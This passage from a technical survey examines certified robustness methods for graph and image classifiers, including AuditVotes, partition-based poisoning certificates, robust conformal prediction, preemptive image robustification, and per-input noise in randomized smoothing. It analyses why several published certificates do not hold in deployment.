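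For certificates, *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the memorization problem as a reason to exclude all validation and test nodes from the training graph. Its method addresses a weakness of smoothing on graphs, where a certificate against many inserted edges requires noise that inserts many edges, and these overwhelm the real ones. The method therefore repairs each noisy graph before classifying it, removing and adding edges according to how similar the nodes' features are. The repair rule uses only features, so it also works for new nodes. A filter then discards votes in which the base classifier has low confidence. Smoothing assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the repair step can count as part of it. The filter needs a new proof, which the paper provides.

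On Citeseer, with up to 20 inserted edges, Lai and colleagues' method raises certified accuracy from 14.7 to 72.6 percent. The starting point is below the roughly 17 percent that random guessing would score on Citeseer's six classes. Clean accuracy before the improvement is also 14.7 percent, which is what a classifier would get if it gave every node the same label. The large relative gains they report elsewhere, such as 409 percent on Cora-ML, should be read with such low starting points in mind.

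An MLP is a more demanding baseline. It ignores edges, so its accuracy is also its certified accuracy against any number of edge changes. It trains only on the labeled nodes, so its accuracy does not depend on whether the test nodes were in the graph. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) report an MLP accuracy of 70.4 percent on Citeseer in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*.

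| Model on Citeseer | Permitted insertions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed GCN, standard training | 3 edges | 1.7% |
| Smoothed GPRGNN, adversarial training | 3 edges | 70.7% |
| Smoothing without AuditVotes | 20 edges | 14.7% |
| Smoothing with AuditVotes | 20 edges | 72.6% |
| MLP | Any number | 70.4% |

The first two rows come from the inductive experiments of Gosch and colleagues, which used only 20 labeled training nodes per class. The MLP had 633 labels in total and would probably do worse with so few. The three groups also divided the nodes differently, so differences of two points mean little. Still, the strongest certified accuracy for new nodes is about the same as the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges. The protocol no longer rewards a model for memorizing the graph, but a model can still earn a certified score while barely using the graph.

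Memorization would also distort tests of robust conformal prediction. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, and uses held-out labeled examples to set the threshold for including a label. Robust versions maintain this guarantee when an adversary perturbs the test input, usually by returning larger sets. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), the set includes a label if its score is above a threshold on at least a fraction p of the noisy copies of the input.

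For Gaussian noise, the formula behind the smoothing radius also gives the lowest this share can fall when the input moves by r. That minimum depends on p and not on the input, so one calculation covers every test point. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the required share falls to 78 percent, and more labels enter the prediction set. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that about 150 noisy copies per image are enough on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods needed around 10,000.

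Their approach also works with random edge changes, but it is unnecessary if the defender has stored the graph with its clean test nodes. The defender can then compute the ordinary prediction sets on the stored graph, and an attack on the edges changes neither their size nor how often they contain the right label. Comparing robust methods by set size is informative only if the defender cannot do this.

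### Poisoning leaves no clean graph to store

Premise 1 also fails when the attack comes before training. In a poisoning attack, the adversary changes the graph's edges or labels before the defender receives it, so a stored copy would contain those changes. The transductive protocol is then legitimate even for a worst-case guarantee.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues certify node classification against such an adversary, who may change labels, edges or both but not the node features. They adapt a method from image classification:

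1. Divide the edges, the labels or both into k groups, using a fixed function of the node features to decide which group each item belongs to.
2. Train a separate classifier on each group.
3. Label each test node by a majority vote of the k classifiers.

Each changed label, and each inserted or deleted edge, affects only one group and so at most one vote. The assignment to groups depends only on features, which the adversary cannot change, so tampering with one item cannot move another to a different group. In the worst case, a changed vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If 600 of 800 classifiers vote for one topic and 200 for another, 199 changes cannot reverse the result. A 200th change could create a tie, which a fixed ordering of the classes decides.

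With k groups, the guarantee can cover at most k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee needs many groups. That is difficult on graphs, which have few labels and few edges per node. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each classifier is trained on only about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote is about 40 percent accurate. A single GCN trained on all the labels is 78.8 percent accurate. When the edges are split into more than 50 groups, the resulting graphs have almost no connections left.

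Gosch, Chen and colleagues therefore add provisional labels and edges within each group. They spread the known labels to neighboring nodes, train a network on these labels, and add its most confident predictions as further labels. They also add edges between nodes that a network confidently assigns to the same class. They generate these additions separately for each group, so one poisoned item still affects only one vote. The additions usually restore clean accuracy to between 70 and 80 percent. The method assumes that connected nodes tend to share a class, and on synthetic graphs it began to help only when at least 60 percent of edges joined nodes of the same class.

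Self-training causes no leakage here, even if it gives the test nodes provisional labels. Those labels come from data that the adversary has already had the chance to poison, and the proof covers the whole labeling procedure.

The MLP is again a simple alternative when the adversary changes only edges. Gosch, Chen and colleagues plot its accuracy as a line and count only results above it. An undefended GCN beats the MLP by 10.6 points on PubMed, 8.4 on Cora and 4.8 on Cora-ML, but is 2.9 points worse on Citeseer. The MLP is a fair baseline because, unlike the memorizing model, it loses accuracy in exchange for its immunity wherever the edges are informative.

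No such shortcut exists for label poisoning, since every classifier needs labels. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, certified accuracy is 66.5 percent (with a standard deviation of 17.8 points) when the adversary may flip 5 percent of the labels, and 36.2 percent at 10 percent. An exact method gets 68.7 and 32.6 percent, but it works only for very small label sets, and its proof assumes infinitely wide networks.

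Even with a sound proof, the scores can be higher than they would be on other nodes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues chose how many edges to add for each data set from curves of certified accuracy on the test nodes rather than the validation nodes, which looks like tuning on the test set.

### Altering an image before the adversary receives it

A person who uploads a photograph to a website that labels images automatically has legitimate access to the clean image before an adversary can intercept the upload and perturb it. *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks* (Moon, An and Song, 2022) proposes that the owner use this time to make a small change to the photograph that protects it.

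Let x be the original, δ the largest change the owner accepts, and ε the largest change the adversary can make. The owner looks for an image x_r within δ of x whose label stays the same everywhere within ε of x_r. The procedure alternates between attack and defense:

1. Start with x_r = x, or with a random image within δ of x.
2. Search for several adversarial examples within ε of x_r, each from a different random starting point.
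3. Change x_r slightly in the direction that makes these attacks less successful on average.
4. If x_r is now more than δ away from x, move it back to that distance, and return to step 2.

Owners rarely know the correct label, so the procedure protects the label the classifier gives the original image. If that label is wrong, the procedure makes the mistake harder to change. Moon and colleagues also train classifiers on images altered in this way, so that more photographs have a well-protected image nearby.

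Steps 2 and 3 rely on attacks that may miss a successful perturbation, so the procedure alone doesn't prove that x_r is robust. If the classifier is smoothed, the owner or the website can certify x_r like any other image. Moon and colleagues report that their method improves the robustness of both ordinary and smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

This improvement is limited because altering a correctly labeled image by δ adds at most δ to its smoothing radius. If the owner accepts a change of 0.5, an image with a radius of 0.3 can reach at most 0.8. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on the altered images therefore cannot exceed its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on the originals.

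The website never receives the original, so memorizing it does not make this setting trivial. If the owner could send the website a trusted copy or a digital signature by another route, the website could detect any change without a robust classifier. The procedure is also inductive, so results on unused test photographs can support a claim about future photographs whose owners apply the same rule.

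The guarantee depends on whether the adversary's limit is measured from the altered image x_r or the original x. If the adversary must stay within ε of x_r, a certificate at x_r with a radius above ε holds even against an adversary who knows the whole procedure. Moon and colleagues also consider an adversary who knows that the owner has altered the image and tries to produce an adversarial example within ε of the original. The alteration does not remove any adversarial examples near x, because the classifier is unchanged. It protects the owner only as long as the adversary cannot work out x, so the owner must discard the original. Smoothing does not certify that x will stay hidden. A certificate at x_r that covered every image within ε of x would need a radius of about ε + δ, and the original would then already have had a radius of at least ε.

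## Choosing a noise level for each test input, and why the standard certificate fails

Ordinary randomized smoothing uses one noise level σ for every input. Several research groups have tried to get larger certified radii by choosing σ separately for each test image. This raises certified accuracy on the standard benchmarks by several percentage points, but the usual radius formula does not guarantee those radii.

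### Why one noise level is a compromise

The certified radius is the product σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level and p is the share of noisy copies that get the leading class. Raising σ obscures more of the image, which tends to lower p and therefore Φ⁻¹(p). *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this trade-off is why accuracy and radius are hard to maximize together.

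Sampling caps the radius at about 3.81σ, so low noise rules out large radii even for the easiest images. This is another reason to use more noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, break down what happens to unperturbed CIFAR-10 images as the noise increases. The last column of the table adds the cap on the radius.

| Noise level σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Largest possible radius |
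|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4% | 3.8% | 14.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 74.8% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 65.2% | 16.6% | 18.2% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47.2% | 29.0% | 23.8% | 3.81 |

Abstentions account for almost three quarters of the lost accuracy. They increase because heavy noise spreads the votes over several classes, so fewer images have a clear majority. Heavy noise also lowers accuracy more for some classes than others. Súkeník and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which accuracy on cats fell from 67 to 22 percent as σ rose from 0.12 to 1.0, while accuracy on ships was still 68 percent. The proposed explanation is that cat images tend to lie in small, enclosed regions of the input space, so the noise moves most copies of an image out of its region.

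A classifier with a single number as its input shows both effects. Suppose the base classifier returns A when the input lies between −1 and 1, and B otherwise. At the input 0, σ = 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.954 and a certified radius of 0.845. Raising σ to 1 reduces these to 0.68 and 0.48. Above about σ = 1.48, most noisy copies fall outside the interval, so the prediction changes to B. At the input 5, which lies 4 units from the nearest A, σ = 0.5 can certify a radius of at most 1.9, while σ = 1 certifies about 3.6. No single σ therefore gives the largest possible radius at both inputs.

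Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) found in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the noise level that gives the largest certified radius varies substantially across CIFAR-10 test images.

### Maximizing the radius at each input

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, search for this best noise level directly. They use a base classifier that returns a probability F_c for each class c, not just a label, because probabilities change smoothly with σ. If A is the class predicted at a starting noise level σ₀, the objective is

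σ*(x) = argmax over σ of (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(E F_A(x + ε)) − Φ⁻¹(max over c ≠ A of E F_c(x + ε))],

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and E is the average over that noise. The expression being maximized is the certified radius from Cohen and colleagues' general formula. The network's weights stay fixed, and only σ varies.

Gradient ascent requires the derivative of this radius with respect to σ. This derivative is difficult to estimate from samples whose distribution depends on σ, because the estimates vary a lot. Alfarra and colleagues therefore use the reparameterization trick, writing ε = σz, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The distribution of z does not depend on σ, so σ is only a multiplier in the network's input, x + σz, and backpropagation can compute the derivative.

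The search runs as follows for each image:

1. Set σ to σ₀, the noise level from training.
2. Draw n copies of z, multiply them by the current σ and add them to the image.
3. Average the network's class probabilities over the n noisy images, and take the two highest averages.
4. Compute the radius from these two numbers, and its derivative with respect to σ.
5. Add 0.0001 times the derivative to σ, and return to step 2 until K rounds are complete.

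The standard procedure then certifies the image at the final σ. The search takes little computation because most of the experiments use n = 1. With K = 400, it raises the average time per ImageNet image from 109.5 to 136 seconds.

Some implementation details make large noise levels more likely. The published code limits the averages in step 3 to between 0.02 and 0.98. When the leading class's average is above this range and the runner-up's is below it, the derivative is always 2.05, so σ grows by about 0.0002 per round regardless of the image. Over 900 rounds, the number used in Alfarra and colleagues' timing test on CIFAR-10, σ would grow by 0.18.

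The objective may also have no finite maximum. If one class occupies most of the input space, increasing σ eventually makes that class dominant everywhere, and the computed radius grows without limit. Súkeník and colleagues point out that K therefore limits σ as well as the computing time.

A related problem is that the code uses whichever class currently leads, although the written objective holds A fixed. In the interval example, B leads at input 0 when σ = 2, so a search that starts there keeps raising σ to increase the radius for B and ends with a large radius for the wrong label.

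Alfarra and colleagues tested the search with three ways of training the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' method adds Gaussian noise to the training images. SmoothAdv trains on images chosen to fool the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term to the training objective that rewards larger certified radii. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with the fixed-noise results showing the best of several noise levels.

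| Training method | Data set | Fixed noise | Per-input noise in certification | Per-input noise in training and certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| SmoothAdv | CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| SmoothAdv | ImageNet | 54.6% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| MACER | CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

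Changing only the certification step adds 2.8 to 8.7 points at this radius. The effect at radius zero is mixed. With Cohen and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy falls from 79.9 to 77.2 percent.

Per-input noise in training cannot make a certificate false. But both columns on the right also use per-input noise in certification, so all the gains depend on whether the formula is still valid when the noise level varies by input.

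### A radius for a different classifier

Each noise level σ defines its own smoothed classifier, g_σ. When the search picks σ(x) for an image x, the formula proves that the classifier with noise level σ(x) returns the same class throughout the ball around x. A deployed system that receives a perturbed image x′ runs the search again at x′ and predicts with the resulting noise level, σ(x′). If σ(x′) differs from σ(x), the system uses a different classifier, and the proof does not apply to its prediction.

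The interval classifier shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a rule assigns σ = 0.5 at the input 0. The formula then certifies class A for every input closer than 0.845. Now suppose the same rule assigns σ = 3 at the input 0.4. The probability of A there is

Φ((1 − 0.4)/3) − Φ((−1 − 0.4)/3) = Φ(0.20) − Φ(−0.47) ≈ 0.26,

so the prediction is B. An adversary who moves the input by 0.4, less than half the certified radius, has changed the prediction. With noise of 0.5 at both inputs, A would have kept a probability of 0.88 and the certificate would have been true.

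This rule is only an illustration, and nobody has proposed it. Alfarra and colleagues' search would not get from 0.5 to 3 in a few hundred small steps. But the formula does give a larger radius at 3. For the input 0.4, no certificate for A can exceed 0.6, the distance to the nearest input that the base classifier labels B, while noise of 3 yields a radius of 1.94 for B.

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample that uses the objective itself. Their base classifier in the plane returns one class inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and another class everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), the computed radius keeps growing as σ grows, so a long enough search certifies the outside class in a ball that contains the origin. At the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 reduces the noise and returns the inside class, which contradicts that certificate. Súkeník and colleagues concede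 that the example is rather extreme, but it requires only two dimensions and no unusual choice of rule.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the standard certificate does not apply to their classifier, and they add a memory of earlier certified regions to prevent contradictions. The memory never changed a radius in their experiments, so the scores in the table are those the standard formula gives. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about input-dependent noise, because smoothing requires the same noise distribution at the clean and the perturbed input.

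The usual evaluation cannot reveal the problem because it never runs the noise-level search on a perturbed image. To compute certified accuracy, an evaluator runs the search on each clean test image and records a radius. Only an attack that repeats the search at every candidate perturbation would test the classifier as deployed.

The certificates would be true if the system used σ(x) for every perturbed version of x. To do that, it would have to know which clean image each received image came from. This is possible when the defender has the clean test inputs before the attack, but such a defender could simply store the prediction for x along with its noise level. In the inductive setting, the system must work out the noise level from x′ alone.

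### How much the noise level may vary

A proof might still be possible if σ changes only slightly from one input to the next. Súkeník and colleagues work out how small the change must be. They consider an input x₀ with noise σ₀ and a possible perturbed version x₁ with noise σ₁. They ask whether a base classifier that fits p, the certifier's measured probability of class A at x₀, could still give class B a majority at x₁.

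As Zargarbashi and colleagues emphasize, a smoothing certificate depends on the base classifier only through p, so the proof must again allow for the most damaging one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that classifier returns B wherever noise around x₁ is most likely relative to noise around x₀. For N-dimensional inputs, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio at a point z is

N ln(σ₀/σ₁) + ‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²).

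If the noise levels are equal, the terms in ‖z‖² cancel and the boundary between A and B is flat, as in Cohen and colleagues' proof. If they differ, those terms remain and the boundary is a sphere. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the worst-case classifier returns B inside a ball whose center lies beyond x₁ on the line from x₀. When σ₁ is larger, it returns B outside a ball whose center lies on the opposite side of x₀ from x₁. The certifier computes the probability of a ball under Gaussian noise numerically, because it has no simple formula, using the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes the squared length of a Gaussian vector with a shifted center. It can rule out a change of class at x₁ only if the probability of B there is below one half.

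In high dimensions, this probability can exceed one half even when x₁ and x₀ are practically the same image, because the length of a noise vector is almost constant. For CIFAR-10, with N = 3,072, the typical length is 27.7 at noise level 0.5 and 24.9 at noise level 0.45, and both vary by only about 0.3. A base classifier could return A when a noisy copy is more than 26.3 away from the original image, and B otherwise. It would then assign A to more than 99.99 percent of the copies at noise level 0.5, and B to more than 99.99 percent at 0.45. The vote at one noise level therefore guarantees nothing about the vote at a level 10 percent lower.

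Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which they call the curse of dimensionality. Let s = σ₁/σ₀ be less than 1. No certificate at x₀ that relies on this worst-case argument can cover x₁, however close it is, if

ln(s²) + 1 − s² < 2 ln(1 − p)/N.

For large N, σ₁ may therefore be smaller than σ₀ by at most a fraction of about √(ln(1/(1 − p))/N). The next table gives the lowest ratio of σ₁ to σ₀ that the theorem allows.

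| Probability p | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

At p = 0.999, the noise level may fall by at most 4.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 percent on ImageNet. The last row is the most lenient case in practice, because 0.99993 is the highest lower bound on p that 100,000 noisy copies can give. A similar condition limits increases, and on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999 it excludes any σ₁ more than about 5 percent above σ₀.

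Staying within these limits is necessary but not sufficient, because they apply when x₁ is right next to x₀, and the worst-case probability of B rises as x₁ moves away. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999 and σ₀ = 0.5, constant noise would certify a radius of 1.55. To certify even a radius of 1, a variable rule must keep the noise at or above 0.477 everywhere within that distance of x₀, and in practice even closer to 0.5.

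The noise levels of two random test images must become more alike as the resolution increases. The distance between two typical images grows in proportion to √N, which gives σ more room to change. But the distance from an image to the nearest change of class tends to grow at the same rate, so useful certified balls must grow too. The number of balls that fit between two images therefore stays about the same, while the relative change of σ permitted within each ball shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

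Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for a given σ₀ and p, varying the noise also cannot raise the guaranteed radius above σ₀Φ⁻¹(p), the radius for constant noise. The flat-boundary classifier from the original proof still fits the measurement, and it gives B a majority at any x₁ on the far side of its boundary, whatever the noise there. A variable rule can gain only by choosing a better σ₀ for each input, and that gain must exceed the loss caused by the noise varying nearby.

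These results make it unlikely that Alfarra and colleagues' search produces valid certificates on its own. The search usually estimates each gradient from a single noisy copy, so two runs on the same image can end at different noise levels. Nothing keeps σ within a few percent across a certified ball. Súkeník and colleagues make the same objection to *Insta-RS* (2021), which tries a grid of noise levels for each input. At its largest step size, neighboring grid values differ by at least 3 percent, more than the theorem permits for ImageNet at any p in the table.

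However, Súkeník and colleagues did not measure how much σ changes when someone perturbs a real image, or report a real image whose prediction changed inside its claimed radius. Their worst-case classifier reacts to the exact length of the noise, and a trained network may not. The theorem shows that p cannot justify the published radii, but it does not show that an attack within those radii would succeed.

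### Noise that is constant within each certified ball

The theorem does not exclude a rule that keeps σ constant around each certified input and changes it elsewhere. When σ₁ equals σ₀, the worst-case boundary is flat again and the original formula applies. Sun and colleagues state a theorem that if σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x₀, and the standard formula gives a radius R at x₀, then the variable-noise classifier's prediction stays the same within a distance min(R_σ, R) of x₀.

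Within R_σ, the variable-noise classifier is identical to the one with constant noise σ₀, so Cohen and colleagues' guarantee carries over directly. Sun and colleagues say that they avoid Súkeník and colleagues' limitation by using a different proof, based on how quickly the smoothed probabilities can change, but that proof is not essential. The two theorems are compatible because Súkeník and colleagues' theorem concerns noise that changes inside a certified ball, while Sun and colleagues' theorem requires the noise to stay constant there.

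Outside the ball, σ can jump by any amount, so two distant images may have very different noise levels. Inputs near a jump get smaller certified radii. In the interval example, if the rule assigns σ = 0.5 to every input less than 0.4 away from 0 and a different noise level beyond that, the certified radius at 0 shrinks from 0.845 to 0.4.

The developer must therefore prove that an adversary cannot change the noise level σ. This is a robustness problem like the original one, with σ in place of the label. Proposed solutions either store the regions around earlier inputs or certify a learned noise selector separately.

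### A certified rule with slowly changing noise

Súkeník and colleagues also designed a rule that changes σ continuously but slowly enough for their worst-case analysis to give a positive radius. It sets

σ(x) = σ_b exp(r(d(x) − m)),

where d(x) is the average distance from x to its k nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level, and m is a constant that sets the overall scale. The idea is that an image far from all the training data is probably also far from a change of class and can tolerate more noise. The rule uses only the training set, so the developer can fix it before any test input arrives.

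Moving x by some distance changes d(x) by at most that distance. The logarithm of σ therefore changes by at most r per unit of distance, so at distance R from x₀, σ lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). Súkeník and colleagues prove that the certifier needs to check only these two extremes, because if some noise level in between allows a change of class, one of the extremes does too. The certified radius is the largest R at which the worst-case probability of B stays below one half at both extremes. On CIFAR-10, certifying an image this way takes 15 to 20 seconds, compared with about 15 for the standard method.

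The main CIFAR-10 experiments use r = 0.01, k = 20 and m = 5. Under this rule, σ can change by only about 1 percent per unit of distance, and the average noise is about 5 percent above σ_b. Doubling the noise would require the average distance to the nearest training images to grow by 69, but no two CIFAR-10 images are more than √3,072 (about 55) apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The rule therefore cannot come close to the range of noise levels that motivated per-input noise.

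The improvements are correspondingly small. Certified accuracy is higher than with constant noise at σ_b for base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but generally lower for 0.50. The clearest benefit is that certified accuracy drops less abruptly at the largest radii, because some images now have a slightly higher ceiling on their certified radius. Raising the constant noise level to the rule's average gives certified accuracy at least as high as the rule does. Accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images does not change significantly, and the differences in accuracy between classes stay about the same.

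The results are worse at σ_b = 0.50 because the relevant radii are larger. With σ_b = 0.12, certificates reach less than 0.5, and the noise can vary by only half a percent over that distance. With σ_b = 0.50, they can reach 1.9, and the noise can vary by about 2 percent, which reduces the radius much more. The method does not yet work on ImageNet, where the calculation with the noncentral chi-squared distribution becomes numerically unstable.

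Súkeník and colleagues also tested the rule on artificial data that suited it, with one class inside a narrow cone and the training points densest near the tip. In two dimensions, the rule raised accuracy on unperturbed inputs from 94.3 to 96.0 percent and increased the certified radii. In 400 dimensions, accuracy was 62.3 percent with or without the rule. They suggest that the rule helps less on photographs because the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how different their contents are, and therefore a poor guide to how much noise an image can tolerate.

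## Ways to make per-input noise levels valid

Súkeník and colleagues' rule has a valid certificate because it hardly changes the noise level σ from one image to the next. Other researchers have tried to let σ vary widely while keeping the certificates valid. Each method's proof applies to a particular classifier. In the inductive setting, the proof is useful only if a deployed system can run that classifier on a new image, which an adversary may already have perturbed.

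### Storing earlier certified regions

Alfarra and colleagues add a memory to their search for the best noise level. For every earlier input, the memory holds the image, its predicted class and its certified radius. When a new input arrives, the system finds σ and applies the standard formula, which gives a provisional class and a provisional radius R. It then compares the new ball with every stored ball of a different class. If such a ball has radius R_i and its center is at distance d from the new input, the rules are:

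1. If the two balls do not overlap, the new input keeps its class and radius.
2. If the new input lies inside the stored ball, it takes the stored class, and its radius becomes R or R_i − d, whichever is smaller. The new ball then fits inside the stored one.
3. If the new input lies outside the stored ball but the balls overlap, it keeps its class, and its radius becomes d − R_i. The balls then only touch.

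The system stores the result and moves on to the next input. Stored balls with different classes therefore never overlap.

The outcome depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. Suppose two inputs on a line have different provisional classes, A and B, and each has a provisional radius of 0.7.

| Inputs | First to arrive | Result for the first | Result for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0, B at 0.5 | Input at 0 | A, radius 0.7 | A, radius 0.2 |
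| A at 0, B at 0.5 | Input at 0.5 | B, radius 0.7 | B, radius 0.2 |
| A at 0, B at 1 | Input at 0 | A, radius 0.7 | B, radius 0.3 |
| A at 0, B at 1 | Input at 1 | B, radius 0.7 | A, radius 0.3 |

At a distance of 0.5, the second input falls inside the first ball, so it takes the first input's class and has a radius of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. At a distance of 1, it falls outside and keeps its own class, but its radius shrinks to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If A is the right label for both inputs in the pair at distance 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.2 is 100 percent in one order and zero in the other.

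The certificates hold for the classifier together with its memory. Once the system has stored the label A with a radius of 0.7 around the input 0, it assigns A to every later input within that radius, whatever the network predicts. But a prediction now depends on earlier inputs as well as on the current image, which matters when the perturbed image arrives before the original.

In the earlier example, the classifier returns A between −1 and 1, with σ = 0.5 at the input 0 and σ = 3 at the input 0.4. If the clean input 0 arrives first, the system stores A with a radius of 0.845, and the memory then corrects the prediction at 0.4 from B to A. If the perturbed input 0.4 arrives first, the system stores B with a radius of 1.94. The attack then succeeds with a perturbation of 0.4, although an evaluation on the clean input would have given a certified radius of 0.845.

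The stored error also affects later inputs. If the clean input 0 arrives next, it lies inside the ball of radius 1.94 and also gets the label B. An evasion attack on one image therefore works like a poisoning attack on the images that follow it. Accepting a prediction only if its radius exceeds the adversary's limit does not prevent this, because 1.94 is well above 0.4. With this memory, a radius above the limit proves only that the clean image would get the same label if it arrived afterwards.

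### Why the memory never changed a result

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier depends on the order of the inputs, but they report that the order made no difference in their experiments because they never found two inputs with different predictions and overlapping certified regions. They suggest three reasons for this. Images have so many dimensions that the distance between two images is usually much larger than any radius smoothing can certify. When two images are close, the classifier tends to give them the same label. The search also chose noise levels of at most about 1, which limits the radii to about 4.

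These reasons are plausible, but they also show why the result is weak evidence about whether the certificates hold under attack. The dangerous conflict is between an image and its own perturbed version, which a standard test set does not contain. Two unrelated test images are too far apart to conflict, even if an attack would break both certificates.

Alfarra and colleagues also observe that the memory would work in principle with arbitrary radii. They argue that this would lower the score, because very large balls would capture later inputs from other classes, while very small ones would show little robustness. But on a test set of widely separated images, a radius between these extremes can raise the score. Suppose no two test images with different predictions are closer than 5. The system could run an ordinary network without noise and assign every image a radius of 2.5, and balls with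 different predictions would not overlap. If the network labeled 95 percent of the images correctly, its certified accuracy at radius 2.5 would be 95 percent, whereas Alfarra and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result at that radius is 0.7 percent.

Every certificate in this example holds for the classifier with its memory, provided the clean images arrive first. The memory has turned the network into a lookup classifier for the test set. This design is reasonable for a defender who can load the clean images into the memory before the attack. For anyone else, the radii are meaningful only if they reflect how the network behaves around each image, and the memory does not check whether they do.

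A 2021 method by Wang and colleagues uses stored regions only to set the noise level. According to Sun and colleagues, it divides the input space into balls at test time and assigns one noise level σ to each ball. The network still predicts the label, so predictions inside a ball come from an ordinary smoothed classifier with constant noise. This is a better basis for a certificate, but the first input to arrive in a ball still determines its noise level, and in deployment that input may be perturbed.

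In either version, the system has to store every image it has certified and compare each new one with all of them. At one byte per pixel value, a million ImageNet inputs take up about 150 gigabytes. Sun and colleagues add that the system cannot process inputs in parallel, since each result may depend on the one before.

### Taking the noise from the clean image

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* proposes UCAN, a method that adapts the noise to each image and needs no memory. It also lets the noise differ between pixels. UCAN adds σ_iε_i + μ_i to pixel i, where ε is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every pixel, σ_i scales the noise in that pixel, and μ_i shifts its mean.

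If ordinary smoothing would give a radius of R for the measured vote, UCAN certifies every perturbation δ that satisfies

√(Σ(δ_i/σ_i)²) ≤ R.

This region is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions with more noise. The certified radius is that of the largest ball inside it, which is R times the smallest σ_i. With two pixels, σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 1 and R = 2, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1 to the first pixel alone or up to 2 to the second alone, and the certified radius is 1. The paper reports a second score that uses the geometric mean of all the σ_i instead of the smallest, so it reflects the region's volume. In this example the second score is 1.41, but the guarantee does not cover every perturbation of that size.

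UCAN can set σ_i and μ_i in three ways. The simplest is a fixed pattern with less noise in the middle of the image, where the important content usually is. The second is a pattern learned once for a whole data set. The third uses a small neural network to produce a pattern from each image, and it accounts for most of the reported gains.

The first two versions use the same noise for every input, so their certificates raise no new problem. For the third, the paper's theorem assumes that the patterns σ(x) and μ(x) depend only on the clean image x and stay the same for every perturbed version of it. The certificate therefore describes the classifier

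g_x(z) = the class that f most often returns for z + σ(x)ε + μ(x),

with multiplication pixel by pixel. Here z is the image to classify, while x is the clean image that determined the noise.

The proof rescales each pixel. With a new base classifier f′(z) = f(x + σ(x)(z − x) + μ(x)), adding ordinary noise to x and applying f′ has the same effect as adding UCAN's noise to x and applying f. A move of δ_i/σ_i in pixel i for f′ corresponds to a move of δ_i for f. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds for any base classifier, including f′, and converting it back to the original scale gives the ellipsoid. The published proof mistakenly scales the image x along with the displacement here, but the definition above fixes the error, and the theorem is correct.

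### What the deployed system would compute

The system needs σ(x) and μ(x) to run g_x on a perturbed image x′, but in the inductive setting it has only x′. The prediction algorithm in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* generates the noise pattern from the image it receives and then counts votes. If that image is x′, the algorithm uses σ(x′) and μ(x′), and thus runs g_x′, which the certificate does not cover.

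The paper identifies this mismatch in earlier methods. It claims to avoid the problem by fixing the noise after observing the clean input and reusing it throughout the certification, and it presents having no memory as an advantage. But the earlier methods used a memory to try to treat a perturbed image the same way as the clean one. Without it, nothing in the prediction algorithm links x′ to the pattern generated for x.

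The average shift μ(x) makes the gap especially wide, because it does not appear in the formula for the certified region. In an extreme design, an ordinary, undefended network predicts the class of the clean image, and one standard picture is stored for each class. If the network predicts "cat", μ(x) is set to the standard cat picture minus x, so adding μ(x) to x gives the standard cat picture. The base classifier labels practically every noisy copy of this picture "cat", so the certified region is as large as sampling permits. The theorem holds because perturbing x while μ(x) is held fixed changes the standard cat picture only slightly.

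The certified accuracy of this design would be close to the undefended network's accuracy on clean images, even at large radii. In deployment, if an adversary fooled the undefended network into guessing "dog", the system would replace the image with the standard dog, so the design is no more robust than the undefended network.

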